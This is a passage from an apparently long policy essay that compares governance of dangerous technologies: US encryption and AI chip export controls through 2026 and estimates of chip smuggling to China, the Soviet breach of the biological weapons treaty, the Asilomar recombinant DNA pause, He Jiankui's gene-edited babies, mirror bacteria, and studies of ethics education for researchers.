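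In January 2000 the government relaxed the rules much further but did not abolish them. The Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) lists the remaining requirements: a review of products before sale, reports after export, and a licence process for sales of strong encryption to foreign governments and armed forces.

The encryption controls restrained large companies with brands and foreign sales to protect, and through them millions of ordinary users, but they did not stop anyone who actively wanted strong encryption. That was acceptable to an agency that wanted most of the world's messages to stay readable. Similar controls would be little use against a technology that one determined person could use to do enormous damage, because the most determined people get hold of it first.

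### The chip rules since October 2022

Developers train and run frontier models on specialised chips, most of which the American company Nvidia designs and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, describes American controls on these chips as expanding "in fits and starts". The main changes so far are these:

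| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China |
| October 2023 | It tightens the limits and covers more chips |
| January 2025 | The outgoing Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system; the Trump administration announces in May that it will not enforce it |
| April 2025 | Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with the earlier limits, also needs a licence; the government lifts this restriction in July, but China then restricts imports |
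| January 2026 | Officials begin to consider sales to China of the more powerful H200 case by case |
| November 2026 | Data centres abroad need licences to rent large amounts of computing to Chinese companies |

Until January 2026, officials reviewed applications to sell the H200 to China under a "presumption of denial", meaning they would refuse by default. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced this with individual review, subject to conditions. An exporter had to certify that sales to China would not delay American orders, and could send China at most half as many chips as it had shipped to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory had to test samples from the shipments, and the Chinese buyer had to screen anyone who used the chips remotely.

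The Commerce Department approved the sale of 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips to China, while companies had sought permission for 3.4 million, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the approvals ran from December 2025 to May 2026 and included 150,000 chips for the internet company Tencent and 75,000 for its rival Alibaba.

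China's own government then held up the deliveries to reduce the country's dependence on American technology. James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026) reported in August that buyers had to keep most of their allowance outside the mainland. By November about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, and several large internet companies had received only about 10,000 each. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) adds that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, then stopped shipping them without saying why. The number of American chips that reach China legally thus depends on both governments, and for much of 2026 China's was the stricter.

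Before the latest American rule took effect on 19 November 2026, Chinese companies could rent restricted chips in foreign data centres without importing any. The rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a licence to supply chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the data centre will provide a "significant" amount of computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo.

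Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of a chip's speed that takes into account the precision of its calculations. The January rule required each chip to score below 21,000 on the same scale, so the threshold equals about 570 chips at that limit. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or stop serving them. Computing for commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops and social media, is exempt.

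The rule also requires licences for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because the Commerce Department thinks buyers there are unusually likely to pass chips on to China. American companies operating in those countries are exempt if the exporter files reports. The rule may already be affecting business. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that customers or suppliers have delayed or cancelled $12.58 billion of AI cloud business since the rule appeared.

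Companies have had trouble keeping up with the export rules. In May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) had to explain that Chinese companies' foreign branches also needed licences to buy chips, a requirement dating from November 2023.

### How many chips were smuggled

Smugglers leave no sales records, so the amount of computing power they have moved into China can only be estimated. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, gives the most detailed estimate. By the end of 2025, it estimates, smugglers had moved chips with the combined computing power of 660,000 Nvidia H100s into China, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

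Epoch AI estimated the number in two ways. The first used the supply of diverted chips. Indictments and news investigations alleged that about 282,000 H100-equivalents had gone missing or left their legal route. Epoch AI reduced this figure for allegations that might be false and chips that might not have reached China, then raised it for undetected smuggling. It guessed that journalists and prosecutors had found about a quarter of the smuggled chips, partly because authorities detect roughly that share of tax evasion, but allowed for anything from 10 to 80 per cent. This method gave a central estimate of 530,000.

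Epoch AI based its second estimate on the black market in China. It multiplied the number of sellers by the volume that each might handle, then added an allowance for buyers who arranged their own smuggling, which gave about 700,000. The two estimates are close, but both depend on news reports and guesses about hidden activity. Two cases account for nearly nine-tenths of the alleged diversions, so the first estimate could change a great deal if either allegation proved unfounded.

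Earlier estimates were lower but overlap with this one. The think tank CNAS (2025) estimated that around 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. It estimated that these chips supplied about 10 per cent of the computing power for training that China acquired that year, with a range from 1 to 40 per cent. Epoch AI's figure for 2024 is 169,000 chips. Much of its higher total comes from 2025, when it believes smugglers switched to newer and faster chips.

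The larger of the two main cases involves servers made by the American company Supermicro. In March 2026 federal prosecutors announced the arrest of a co-founder, Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, whom they accuse of directing a $2.5 billion scheme to send the company's servers to China through a sham company in Southeast Asia. He has pleaded not guilty, and prosecutors did not name Supermicro itself in the case (Fortune, 2026). The chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2026) told a hearing that the alleged smugglers used a hair dryer to loosen serial-number labels and then stuck them on fake server boxes. BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* describes a second case from the same month, in which the FBI arrested three people over an order for 750 servers worth about $170 million. They allegedly signed false statements that the equipment was not going to China.

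The other main case has not led to charges. Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could find only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Nobody has proved where the rest went.

Smugglers still have a strong incentive to take restricted chips to China, where selling them is legal and they may fetch one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. Suppose a smuggler expects to make $50 million on a shipment and has a 25 per cent chance of being caught. In Becker's model of deterrence, the penalty would have to be as bad for him as losing more than $200 million. Prison may well be that bad for a wealthy executive, but the threat of it is much weaker for a middleman who can stay in a country that will not extradite him.

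### Whether the rules slowed Chinese developers

Chinese developers have had far fewer chips than their American rivals, even with smuggling. Epoch AI's central estimate is that smuggled chips provided about 3 per cent of the world's AI computing power and about a third of China's. By those figures, China had roughly 9 per cent of the world's total at the end of 2025, and would have had about 6 per cent without smuggling. The figures leave out chips that Chinese companies rented abroad, which the rules generally allowed at the time.

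Chinese companies stayed competitive despite the chip shortage. In December 2024 DeepSeek reported that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips. The model performed about as well as leading American ones. Nvidia had designed the H800 to comply with the export limits of October 2022, and the United States did not restrict the chip until October 2023. DeepSeek's success is therefore partly evidence of a gap in the first rules. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said a few months before the V3 report that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money.

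The size of the delay is unknown because nobody can observe how well Chinese developers would have done with unlimited chips. The best evidence that they felt it is that they paid high prices on the black market, rented computing abroad and, with their suppliers, sought licences for millions of chips. But the shortage also gave Chinese chipmakers a protected market. James judged that the first H200s came too late for Nvidia because domestic chips had already taken so much of that market. If those chips become good enough, American rules will lose most of their effect, as the encryption rules did when foreign companies offered strong products of their own.

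### Hardware as a point of enforcement

Chips are easier to control than software because someone has to manufacture, sell, transport, install and power them. A few factories make the most advanced chips, and a few companies assemble them into servers. These companies have customers, bank accounts and licences that a government can threaten. The November 2026 rule uses this leverage by requiring chipmakers, exporters and data centres to investigate who owns their customers. It also threatens import restrictions and tighter chip limits against countries that tolerate evasion.

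Inspectors can also count chips, which was impossible with copies of PGP. Nvidia noticed the gap at Megaspeed by comparing the number of chips it had supplied with the number in the buildings. In the Supermicro case, the fake boxes were useful only because someone came to look. One Chinese buyer's $120 million order was so large that Nvidia sent staff to check the installation. None of these checks was enough to stop large-scale smuggling, but each gave smugglers reason to fear being caught.

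An AI model's trained parameters, often called its weights, are stored in a computer file. A government can control access to the model while the developer keeps that file on its own servers. When the US government used export law in June 2026 to make Anthropic withdraw two of its models, the company could comply because customers had no copies. If Anthropic had published the weights, people around the world could have kept using the models whatever the company or the government did.

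A ban on open-weight models would therefore have to stop them before publication. It has a reasonable chance of doing so, since the developer is usually a known company with a large data centre. After publication, the government can punish the person who published the file but cannot get the file back, the same problem it faced when a grand jury investigated Zimmermann. It can still restrict the chips needed to run a large model for thousands of customers, but not the single computer someone uses to run a small one.

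Export law largely reflects this limit. The AI Diffusion Rule created worldwide controls on the weights of some advanced models, as the law firm Hogan Lovells explained at the time, but it exempted weights that a developer had already published. The government never enforced the rule and formally abolished most of it, including the controls on weights, in November 2026.

China has proposed export controls with a similar exemption for technology that is already public through open-source releases. In October 2026 its commerce ministry published a draft list of 23 AI technologies whose export would need permission, including those for building models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft would apply to a company that installed a restricted model abroad, but not to foreigners who used the model through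 a website or an app.

Even perfect chip controls might not work for long, because developers keep finding ways to do the same work with less computing. Suppose the number of chips needed to train a model of a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. A model that takes 100,000 chips now would take about 11,000 in two years and about 400 in five, which is below the November rule's threshold. To keep pace, the government would have to lower its limits until they covered universities and ordinary businesses.

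Supporters of chip controls reply that the most advanced work still needs a great many chips. Developers who discover a more efficient method generally use it to build a better model, not to buy less hardware, and those with the most chips gain the most from it. Figures such as DeepSeek's also cover only the final training run, not the earlier experiments or the chips needed to serve millions of users. A year after DeepSeek showed how much it could do with 2,048 chips, the licence applications covered 3.4 million, so greater efficiency had evidently not satisfied demand.

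Which argument matters more depends on which models are dangerous. If defences catch up with older models, so that only the most advanced models of each year are dangerous, a shortage of chips continues to protect against whoever lacks them. But if any model above a fixed level of ability could cause a catastrophe, chip controls can only delay the danger, because efficiency gains will eventually let small groups reach that level.

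The American government introduced its rules to preserve a military and economic lead over China, and the time gained so far has served that purpose. The rules leave American companies free to train whatever they like. If the danger comes from whichever developer is furthest ahead, restraining the ones behind does little to reduce it. A government that wanted to prevent dangerous development could control it through the same chips, but it would have to require licences at home as well and get help from the other countries that make chips or the machines for producing them. There is a precedent for such cooperation. During the Cold War, the United States, Japan, Australia, New Zealand and most of Western Europe coordinated their export controls through a committee called COCOM.

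## Biology: a treaty broken in secret, a research pause and the gene-edited babies

Governments can count advanced chips because few factories make them. Dangerous biology is harder to inspect, because a factory that makes vaccines can also make weapons, and thousands of university laboratories own the basic equipment. In the 1970s governments tried to restrain it with a treaty, and biologists tried a voluntary research pause. Biologists kept to the pause even though no law required it, while the Soviet Union broke the legally binding treaty for twenty years.

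### The treaty and the Soviet programme

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972, two and a half years after President Nixon ended the American weapons programme. Its members promise never to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, but the treaty has no provision for inspections. A state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Only Russia has ever done so, according to *Biological Weapons Convention* on Kris Yotam's wiki. It complained in 2022 about a supposed weapons programme in Ukraine, a story that others had already debunked.

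The Soviet government had decided to expand its own programme before it signed the treaty. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, dates the decision to between 1969 and 1971 and names its main promoters as Yefim Smirnov, the general in charge of the existing programme, and Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist. Soviet biology had fallen far behind the West's because Stalin and Khrushchev had backed the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who rejected genetics, and Ovchinnikov wanted money to catch up. He reportedly said that the Communist Party's leaders would never pay for ten new medicines, but "offer one weapon and you'll get full support."

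Zilinskas acknowledges that the quotation may be apocryphal. But nearly all the former weapons scientists he and a colleague interviewed thought Ovchinnikov had done the most to win over the leadership, and several said he cared about weapons only as a way to get power and research funds. Probably few people in the Soviet Union understood the new genetics better than he did. His understanding made him a better lobbyist for the weapons, whereas the sceptic expects researchers who understand a danger to restrain themselves.

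Soviet distrust of the United States helped him. The United States destroyed its biological weapons stocks in front of American and foreign journalists. But when Soviet officials toured a former American weapons laboratory in August 1972, their leader complained that the visit was superficial. The KGB told staff at Soviet weapons laboratories that the Americans were still doing the same work in secret. Zilinskas thinks senior intelligence officials must have known this was false. Regular inspections would have made the claim harder to sustain, because they let states prove they are complying as well as exposing those that cheat.

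Much of the new programme belonged to Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that posed as a civilian drug business. It employed about 40,000 people, including about 9,000 scientists and engineers, according to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology. Counting the army, the agriculture ministry and other agencies, about 70,000 people worked on biological weapons, at five military sites and 47 others. These staff figures come from Kenneth Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat who defected in 1992, and may be inexact, but even a programme with half as many people would have been very large to keep secret.

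### How the secret came out

An accident nearly exposed the programme in 1979, when anthrax killed at least 68 people in Sverdlovsk, close to a military laboratory. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) recounts that American analysts soon suspected a leak from the laboratory, while Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat and kept foreign investigators out of the city.

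The CIA asked the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, a long-standing supporter of the weapons ban, to examine its evidence. He doubted the theory of a leak. In 1988 he arranged for Soviet scientists to present their account in the United States, and the next year he told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported their account. He was able to lead a team to Sverdlovsk only in 1992 and 1993. The team mapped where the victims had been and found that most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. Their 1994 paper, summarised in the Meselson Archive's *Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, concluded that the anthrax had escaped from the laboratory. Meselson was an able and independent expert, but he had been wrong for years because he had to rely on second-hand reports and on what the accused government chose to show him.

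By then the West had learned about the wider programme from Vladimir Pasechnik, a scientist who directed a Biopreparat institute and defected to Britain in October 1989. The American and British ambassadors protested in May 1990, and internal papers that the journalist David Hoffman (2010) published in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* show how Moscow responded. Soviet officials met to draft a reply, and that August the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told his American counterpart, "We have no biological weapons." Western experts visited some of the sites in January 1991 and left more suspicious.

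President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme privately to President Bush in February 1992. In May he told a Russian newspaper that military research had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Germ Lab Caused Epidemic in ’79* (1992), he added that the defence minister had been ordered to close the laboratories there but had moved the work to another region. But by 1998, Wampler and Blanton note, a Russian general was again telling reporters that the laboratory had nothing to do with the deaths.

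In terms of Becker's model of deterrence, the Soviet government ran only a small risk of exposure, and it could veto any penalty the Security Council might have imposed. The Soviet Union had run a hidden biological weapons programme since the 1920s, but the ban probably made it more secret. Zilinskas reports that the programme had a higher secrecy classification than nuclear weapons because it was about to become illegal and they were not.

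The case is at least as much of a problem for anyone who trusts researchers' consciences. Thousands of scientists worked on the programme for well over a decade before Pasechnik gave its secrets to the West. Many believed that the Americans were doing the same, and speaking out would have meant prison or worse, so their silence is weak evidence of how researchers behave in a free country. But it does suggest that conscience is a weak safeguard when a government itself wants the dangerous work done. Still, Pasechnik accomplished more by talking than the treaty's complaints procedure ever had.

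The ban on chemical weapons shows how much inspectors can add to a treaty. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 created an inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. OPCW explains that its staff stay at each destruction plant while it operates and watch the work on closed-circuit television. India's NACWC, the national authority for the treaty, counts 2,053 inspections at 46 plants, equal to about 650 years of work for one inspector. In July 2023 the inspectorate confirmed that the United States had destroyed the last weapon in any member's declared stockpile, OPCW (2023) announced. But a government can leave weapons off its declaration. When The New Arab's *Syria's chemical weapon stash '100 percent destroyed'* reported that Syria's declared arsenal was gone, inspectors were still worried by reports of gas attacks there. Bashar al-Assad's government had kept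 at least 42 bombs off its list, and inspectors verified their destruction only in August 2026, after his fall, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026) describes this as the first such destruction in Syria since 2014.

The biological weapons treaty still has no inspectors. Negotiations to add them collapsed in 2001, and members did not put verification back on the agenda until 2022. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reports that by August 2026 diplomats had settled, or nearly settled, 93.5 per cent of a text on strengthening the treaty, with five working days left in December to finish it. One ambassador warned that without agreement the whole process "risks imploding". NTI's *Biological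 Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) says that members remain deeply divided over controls on transfers of biological materials and technology. Even if members agree on the text, inspections would not follow soon, because it mainly lists what future talks about verification might cover.

### The pause on recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join pieces of DNA from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some of them feared that a bacterium altered in this way might escape from a laboratory and spread disease. In April 1974 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg chaired a committee of leading researchers, and that July its members published a letter asking colleagues around the world to put off the most worrying experiments. According to the encyclopedia entry *Asilomar Conference*, the committee also asked the National Institutes of Health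 (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, to set up an advisory panel, and it proposed an international meeting. Researchers put off the experiments, the NIH set up the panel, and the meeting took place.

The meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. About 140 people attended, nearly all of them scientists. The Scientist's *Reconsidering Asilomar* calls those few days contentious and gruelling. By the end, the participants had agreed that most of the work could resume if each experiment had safeguards in proportion to its estimated risk. Some safeguards were physical, such as sealed cabinets and filtered air, and others were biological, such as using weakened organisms that could not survive outside the laboratory. The participants also agreed that a few of the most dangerous experiments should not be done yet.

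The NIH's new panel met in San Francisco as soon as the conference ended. In June 1976 the agency turned the scientists' principles into detailed guidelines and made them a condition of its grants. A university biologist who ignored them risked losing the money that paid for the laboratory. This was in effect regulation, but it covered only people who took federal money. Private companies could legally ignore the guidelines. Congress debated several bills that would have made companies follow them but passed none.

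The agency did use its power. In 1980 Martin Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles, treated two patients abroad with recombinant DNA without his university's approval. He lost federal grants and gave up the chairmanship of his department. Cline knew the rules but thought his patients' needs justified an exception.

The original pause held even though it carried no such penalty. Nobody inspected laboratories, but no serious breach came to light. Several circumstances made restraint easy. Few laboratories had mastered the technique, and their leaders knew one another, so anyone who broke the pause could hardly have published the results without colleagues noticing. Most of the American laboratories relied on the same funder, which was clearly about to make its own rules. The pause lasted only about seven months and covered only certain experiments, so biologists could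 work on something else without falling behind.

There was also little money at stake. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* predicted that the methods would transform molecular biology but acknowledged that they had no practical application yet. But Stanford applied for a patent on the technique while the pause was still in force, and Genentech, the first company based on it, opened in 1976. It is unclear whether the pause would have survived a few more years, with investors waiting for a product.

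Critics of Asilomar object mainly to who attended and what they discussed. Participation was by invitation, and the scientists whose work was in question also wrote the rules for it. The organisers limited the agenda to laboratory safety, which made agreement possible in a few days but left out biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes. While the participants discussed how to prevent accidents, the Soviet government was setting up a secret programme to use the same technique for weapons, and no voluntary pause in the West could have stopped it.

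The public soon insisted on a say anyway. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, worried about a laboratory planned at Harvard, suspended the riskier recombinant DNA work in the city. It asked a board of local residents to review the research, and after several months they recommended allowing it under somewhat stricter conditions than the federal ones. The council made those conditions law in 1977. The residents, who had no scientific training, had reached much the same conclusion as the experts at Asilomar, which counts against the fear that public involvement would have led to a ban.

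### Asilomar as a model for AI

Supporters of self-regulation in AI have drawn on the biologists' example and met at the same venue. Yampolskiy and Fox cited the biologists' guidelines in support of their proposed AI review boards. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with extreme risks, held a conference at Asilomar that produced 23 principles for AI. One was that developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. The signatories included Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI, whose companies later raced each other.

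The biologists' rules had force because in 1976 a single agency could make a scientific consensus a condition of employment for most of the field. The AI principles lacked that backing. No funder had such power over AI in 2017, and none has it now, because the leading developers pay for their work with investors' money and their own sales.

In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell used the history of genetics to rebut the claim that nobody can control research. Biologists had held back from altering the human germline, the genes people pass on to their descendants, despite the possible benefits. But Russell doubted that a ban on research into general-purpose AI would work. He pointed out that much of the progress happens on whiteboards, and that nobody can say in advance which equations to forbid.

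His objection is strongest against controls on ideas. Training a frontier model takes far more than a whiteboard, and like the biologists of 1974, the companies that can do it are few and know one another. But a biologist who waited seven months lost very little, whereas an AI company that waited as long could fall far behind its rivals. The precedent would be more useful for AI if somebody could reduce that risk, for instance by making sure that the rivals stopped too. AI companies' own training pauses provide a more direct test.

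### The gene-edited babies

The restraint that impressed Russell had already failed once. In November 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. He had tried to disable a gene that HIV uses to infect cells. The fathers in his trial had HIV, but a standard laboratory procedure already prevented them from passing it to their children, so he exposed the babies to the risks of an untested technique for little medical benefit. He said the edit had not fully worked in one twin, who would not be protected from HIV. Another woman was pregnant with a third edited child.

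Cohen (2019), in *The untold story of the ‘circle of trust’*, gives the fullest account of what went wrong. Most scientists in the field thought it far too early to edit embryos for a pregnancy. Rules in many countries, including China's, arguably forbade it, though the wording was often loose. Chinese health ministry guidelines had barred fertility clinics since 2003 from altering the genes of embryos for reproduction, but violations carried no criminal penalty.

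The leading statement of professional opinion came in February 2017, when a committee of the American national academies of sciences, engineering and medicine concluded that trials of embryo editing "might be permitted" if they met strict criteria. The committee wanted each country to regulate as it saw fit and scientists to regulate themselves through professional guidelines. When a bioethicist asked He Jiankui at dinner whether he understood those principles, he replied that he felt he had complied with all of them.

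He Jiankui must have known the norm, because he had preached it. In January 2017 he attended a small meeting in California on the ethics of gene editing. Afterwards he wrote that creating gene-edited humans before solving the safety problems would be "extremely irresponsible behavior". Five weeks later he applied to a hospital ethics committee for approval to create them. That July he told another conference to proceed slowly, since one failure might ruin the whole field, without mentioning that he was already recruiting couples. Ethics discussions had taught him what to say, but perhaps he also persuaded himself that his experiment met the standard. That would be a harder problem for educators than hypocrisy.

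Many others had a chance to stop him. He's publicist later listed about sixty people outside the study who had known or suspected what he was doing. Their reactions varied a good deal:

- Matthew Porteus, a Stanford doctor who had helped write the academies' report, angrily told He for more than half an hour why the plan was wrong, and then assumed that he had talked him out of it.
- Stephen Quake, He's former supervisor at Stanford, advised against the experiment and then urged him to get proper ethical approval. On hearing of the pregnancy he wrote, "Wow, that's quite an achievement!"
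- Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate, told He that he was risking the child's health, and asked not to be kept informed. The Associated Press found that he nevertheless remained an adviser to He's company.
- Michael Deem, He's doctoral supervisor at Rice University, was in the room when the first couples discussed their consent. Williams, in *The US Scientists Who Knew About CRISPRed Babies*, cites a later report that Deem regularly received data from the trial, which he denies through his lawyers.

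None of the sixty raised a public alarm. Kofler (2019), in *Why were scientists silent over gene-edited babies?*, writes that those who later spoke about it had felt uneasy but defended their silence by citing, among other reasons, uncertainty about what He intended. Their position was awkward because no international body existed to take such a report, and a mistaken accusation could have damaged an innocent colleague's career. But a professional norm depends on colleagues to enforce it, and these colleagues mostly just gave private advice, which He could ignore without penalty.

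Antonio Regalado, a journalist at MIT Technology Review, exposed the experiment after finding descriptions of it in an official Chinese register of clinical trials, where He had posted them without telling his publicist. On 29 November, three days after the story broke, the Chinese government ordered the team to stop work, as Sentinel Colorado reported. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen convicted He of practising medicine illegally. It sentenced him to three years in prison, as The Scientist reported, and fined him three million yuan. Two colleagues received lighter sentences.

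The court had to rely on a law against unlicensed doctors because China had no specific crime of making gene-edited babies. The legislature soon created one, and since March 2021 implanting a gene-edited or cloned human embryo in a person or an animal has been punishable by up to seven years in prison in serious cases. The civil code, which took effect two months earlier, also requires research on human genes and embryos to obey the law and not endanger health.

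It is unclear whether an earlier law would have stopped him. He had discussed a business in "genetic medical tourism" with a consultant, and considered basing it in Thailand because the rules there might be friendlier. This suggests that he paid attention to the law, but might have moved to avoid a strict one. The hospital also said that somebody had probably forged the signatures on his ethics approval. If he forged them, a clearer ban might not have deterred him either, though the prospect of seven years in prison might have scared off the embryologists and doctors whose help he needed.

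Scientists still disagree about whether their leaders share the blame. The historian Benjamin Hurlbut thinks they do. He argues that the academies' report followed the Asilomar model, in which a small group led by scientists decides how society should govern science, and that it failed to set a clear enough limit. Hurlbut also thinks that calling He a rogue lets the profession avoid learning from the failure. The report's defenders answer that He ignored its criteria, and one of them, Alta Charo, asked whether anyone could believe that a call for a moratorium would have changed his mind. Her question is fair, but it also weakens the case for relying on guidelines, because someone who would have ignored a moratorium would have been unlikely to follow milder advice. Richard Hynes, who also helped write the report, conceded that self-regulation had failed in this case and called it an important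 adjunct to government regulation.

Norms and a belated prosecution may be tolerable protection when a breach harms a few people. He Jiankui's experiment exposed three children to unknown risks, and governments had time to respond before anyone repeated it on a large scale. The same protection would be far too weak for an experiment that could endanger everyone the first time somebody tried it.

### Mirror bacteria

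Some biologists now believe they have identified such an experiment. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a pair of gloves, but life on Earth uses only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would consist of the opposite forms. Nobody has made one. These biologists worry that the immune systems of people, animals and plants would largely fail to recognise it, and that it could spread with few natural enemies.

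In December 2024, 38 prominent scientists warned of these risks and asked researchers, funders and governments to develop safeguards. Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that leading scientists in China, the United States and Europe, including several who had been trying to create mirror bacteria, now agree that nobody should. Scientists rarely abandon their own research goals like this. The mirror-bacteria scientists acted well before the danger was real, whereas the biologists of 1974 already had the technique.

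In February 2025 a conference marking the fiftieth anniversary of Asilomar produced an appeal that nobody create mirror life unless further research "convincingly demonstrates that it would not pose severe risks". ECOticias counted nearly 100 signatories. Scientists met again in Paris that June and in Manchester later in the year. The bioethics committee of UNESCO, the United Nations' scientific and cultural agency, recommended a precautionary global moratorium.

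Binding rules have come more slowly. According to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, UKRI, Britain's main public research funder, has only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that could be misused. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert, told the magazine he was disappointed that the warning had not led to an immediate moratorium. Funders would be the natural place to start, since the NIH's grant conditions gave the Asilomar principles their force. Meanwhile, BBC Science Focus reports that in March 2026 the United Nations' scientific advisory board found that the ability to develop mirror life was growing, because laboratories had already built several of the basic parts.

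Not everyone accepts the warning. AAI (2025), the American Association of Immunologists, reports that one immunologist, Dr Perrin, thought the risk assessment paid too little attention to the immune system's ability to respond and to the many drugs that might work against mirror bacteria. The blog essay *Mirror Life* argues that scientists have repeatedly called for bans on new techniques that went on to bring benefits without the predicted disasters. The history of recombinant DNA partly supports this, since the NIH relaxed its guidelines within a few years as the feared hazards failed to appear. But past false alarms are weak evidence about a new alarm with a different cause, and the early precautions on recombinant DNA placed little burden on researchers.

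Giving up mirror bacteria should also require little sacrifice. Carnegie finds that they appear to offer no substantial benefit, whereas nuclear weapons gave their owners a strategic advantage. No company is waiting to sell mirror bacteria. Several of the projects on Maas's list of abandoned technologies were easy to drop for similar reasons. AI developers face far stronger temptations, so a successful ban on mirror life would not show that they could restrain themselves.

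The harder decision for biologists is how early to stop. Individual mirror molecules could make useful drugs, partly because the body breaks them down more slowly, and chemists do not want to lose them. But some of the tools for making them would also help someone build a mirror cell. The University of Kent's *A New Social Compact to Grapple with ‘Mirror Life’* describes an October 2025 workshop in Washington that discussed these governance questions and how to involve the public, whom the organisers of the first Asilomar meeting had left out.

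## Does ethics training change what researchers do?

Whether ethics training changes what people go on to do is largely unknown, because few studies have looked. Educators and psychologists have tested ethics teaching many times, often on students, and it seems to improve scores on tests about the rules, at least for a while. Sceptics of regulation expect education to restrain most researchers. He Jiankui edited embryos even though he could explain why it was irresponsible, but one case proves little about researchers in general.

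### Making researchers want safe designs

The most careful argument for education is that laws depend on it. Baum (2017), in *On the promotion of safe and socially beneficial artificial intelligence*, contrasted extrinsic measures, which constrain, reward or punish AI researchers from outside, with intrinsic measures, which make researchers want safe designs. Most earlier proposals were extrinsic. They were based on the assumption that researchers would not choose safety unprompted, so they required a way to catch and punish those who disobeyed.

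Baum mainly argues that a rule's success may depend on how people react to it. Most dog owners clean up after their dogs as the law requires, although the police rarely enforce it. But a ban on burning the American flag might lead people to burn more flags, because doing so would become a protest against censorship. By the same reasoning, AI researchers will help a safety rule work if they think it is sensible and look for loopholes if they resent it. The flag example is only a prediction, and Baum had to borrow evidence from fields such as environmental protection because hardly anyone had studied how to influence AI researchers.

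He suggested several ways to change what researchers want. Conferences and research groups that openly promote safe AI can establish a social norm, so that newcomers see caution as normal. The choice of messenger also matters, because researchers may ignore an activist but listen to a respected colleague, or to a carmaker or army that might fund them and needs reliable AI. Campaigners can also choose how they frame the problem, since talk of a "race" to build AGI implies that somebody will win, when a race run without regard for safety might end badly for everyone. They can also attach a stigma to reckless work, though this is close to a punishment and may make researchers defensive.

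Baum also thought that researchers who publicly say they care about safety might come to care about it, because people dislike contradicting themselves. He Jiankui is a counterexample. He published his warning about gene-edited babies and within weeks applied for permission to make them.

In a later paper, *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2018) argued that changing a norm is often more effective than persuading researchers one at a time, and that the result may last. His examples were the norms against slavery, racism and sexism. All three had help from the law. The United States ended slavery through war and a constitutional amendment, and legal segregation through court rulings and statutes. These examples fit his earlier argument, that rules and motives support each other, better than they fit an argument for relying on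 education alone.

### Codes of ethics

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large professional society for computer scientists, has had a code of ethics since 1972. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested whether the code affects decisions. They asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine that they had just joined a company as lead developer. About half (29 students and 49 professionals) read that the company's culture was based on the ACM code, saw a short version of it and could open the full text. The others read only that the company had strong ethical standards. Everyone then said what they would do in 11 situations, many of them adapted from dilemmas programmers had posted online.

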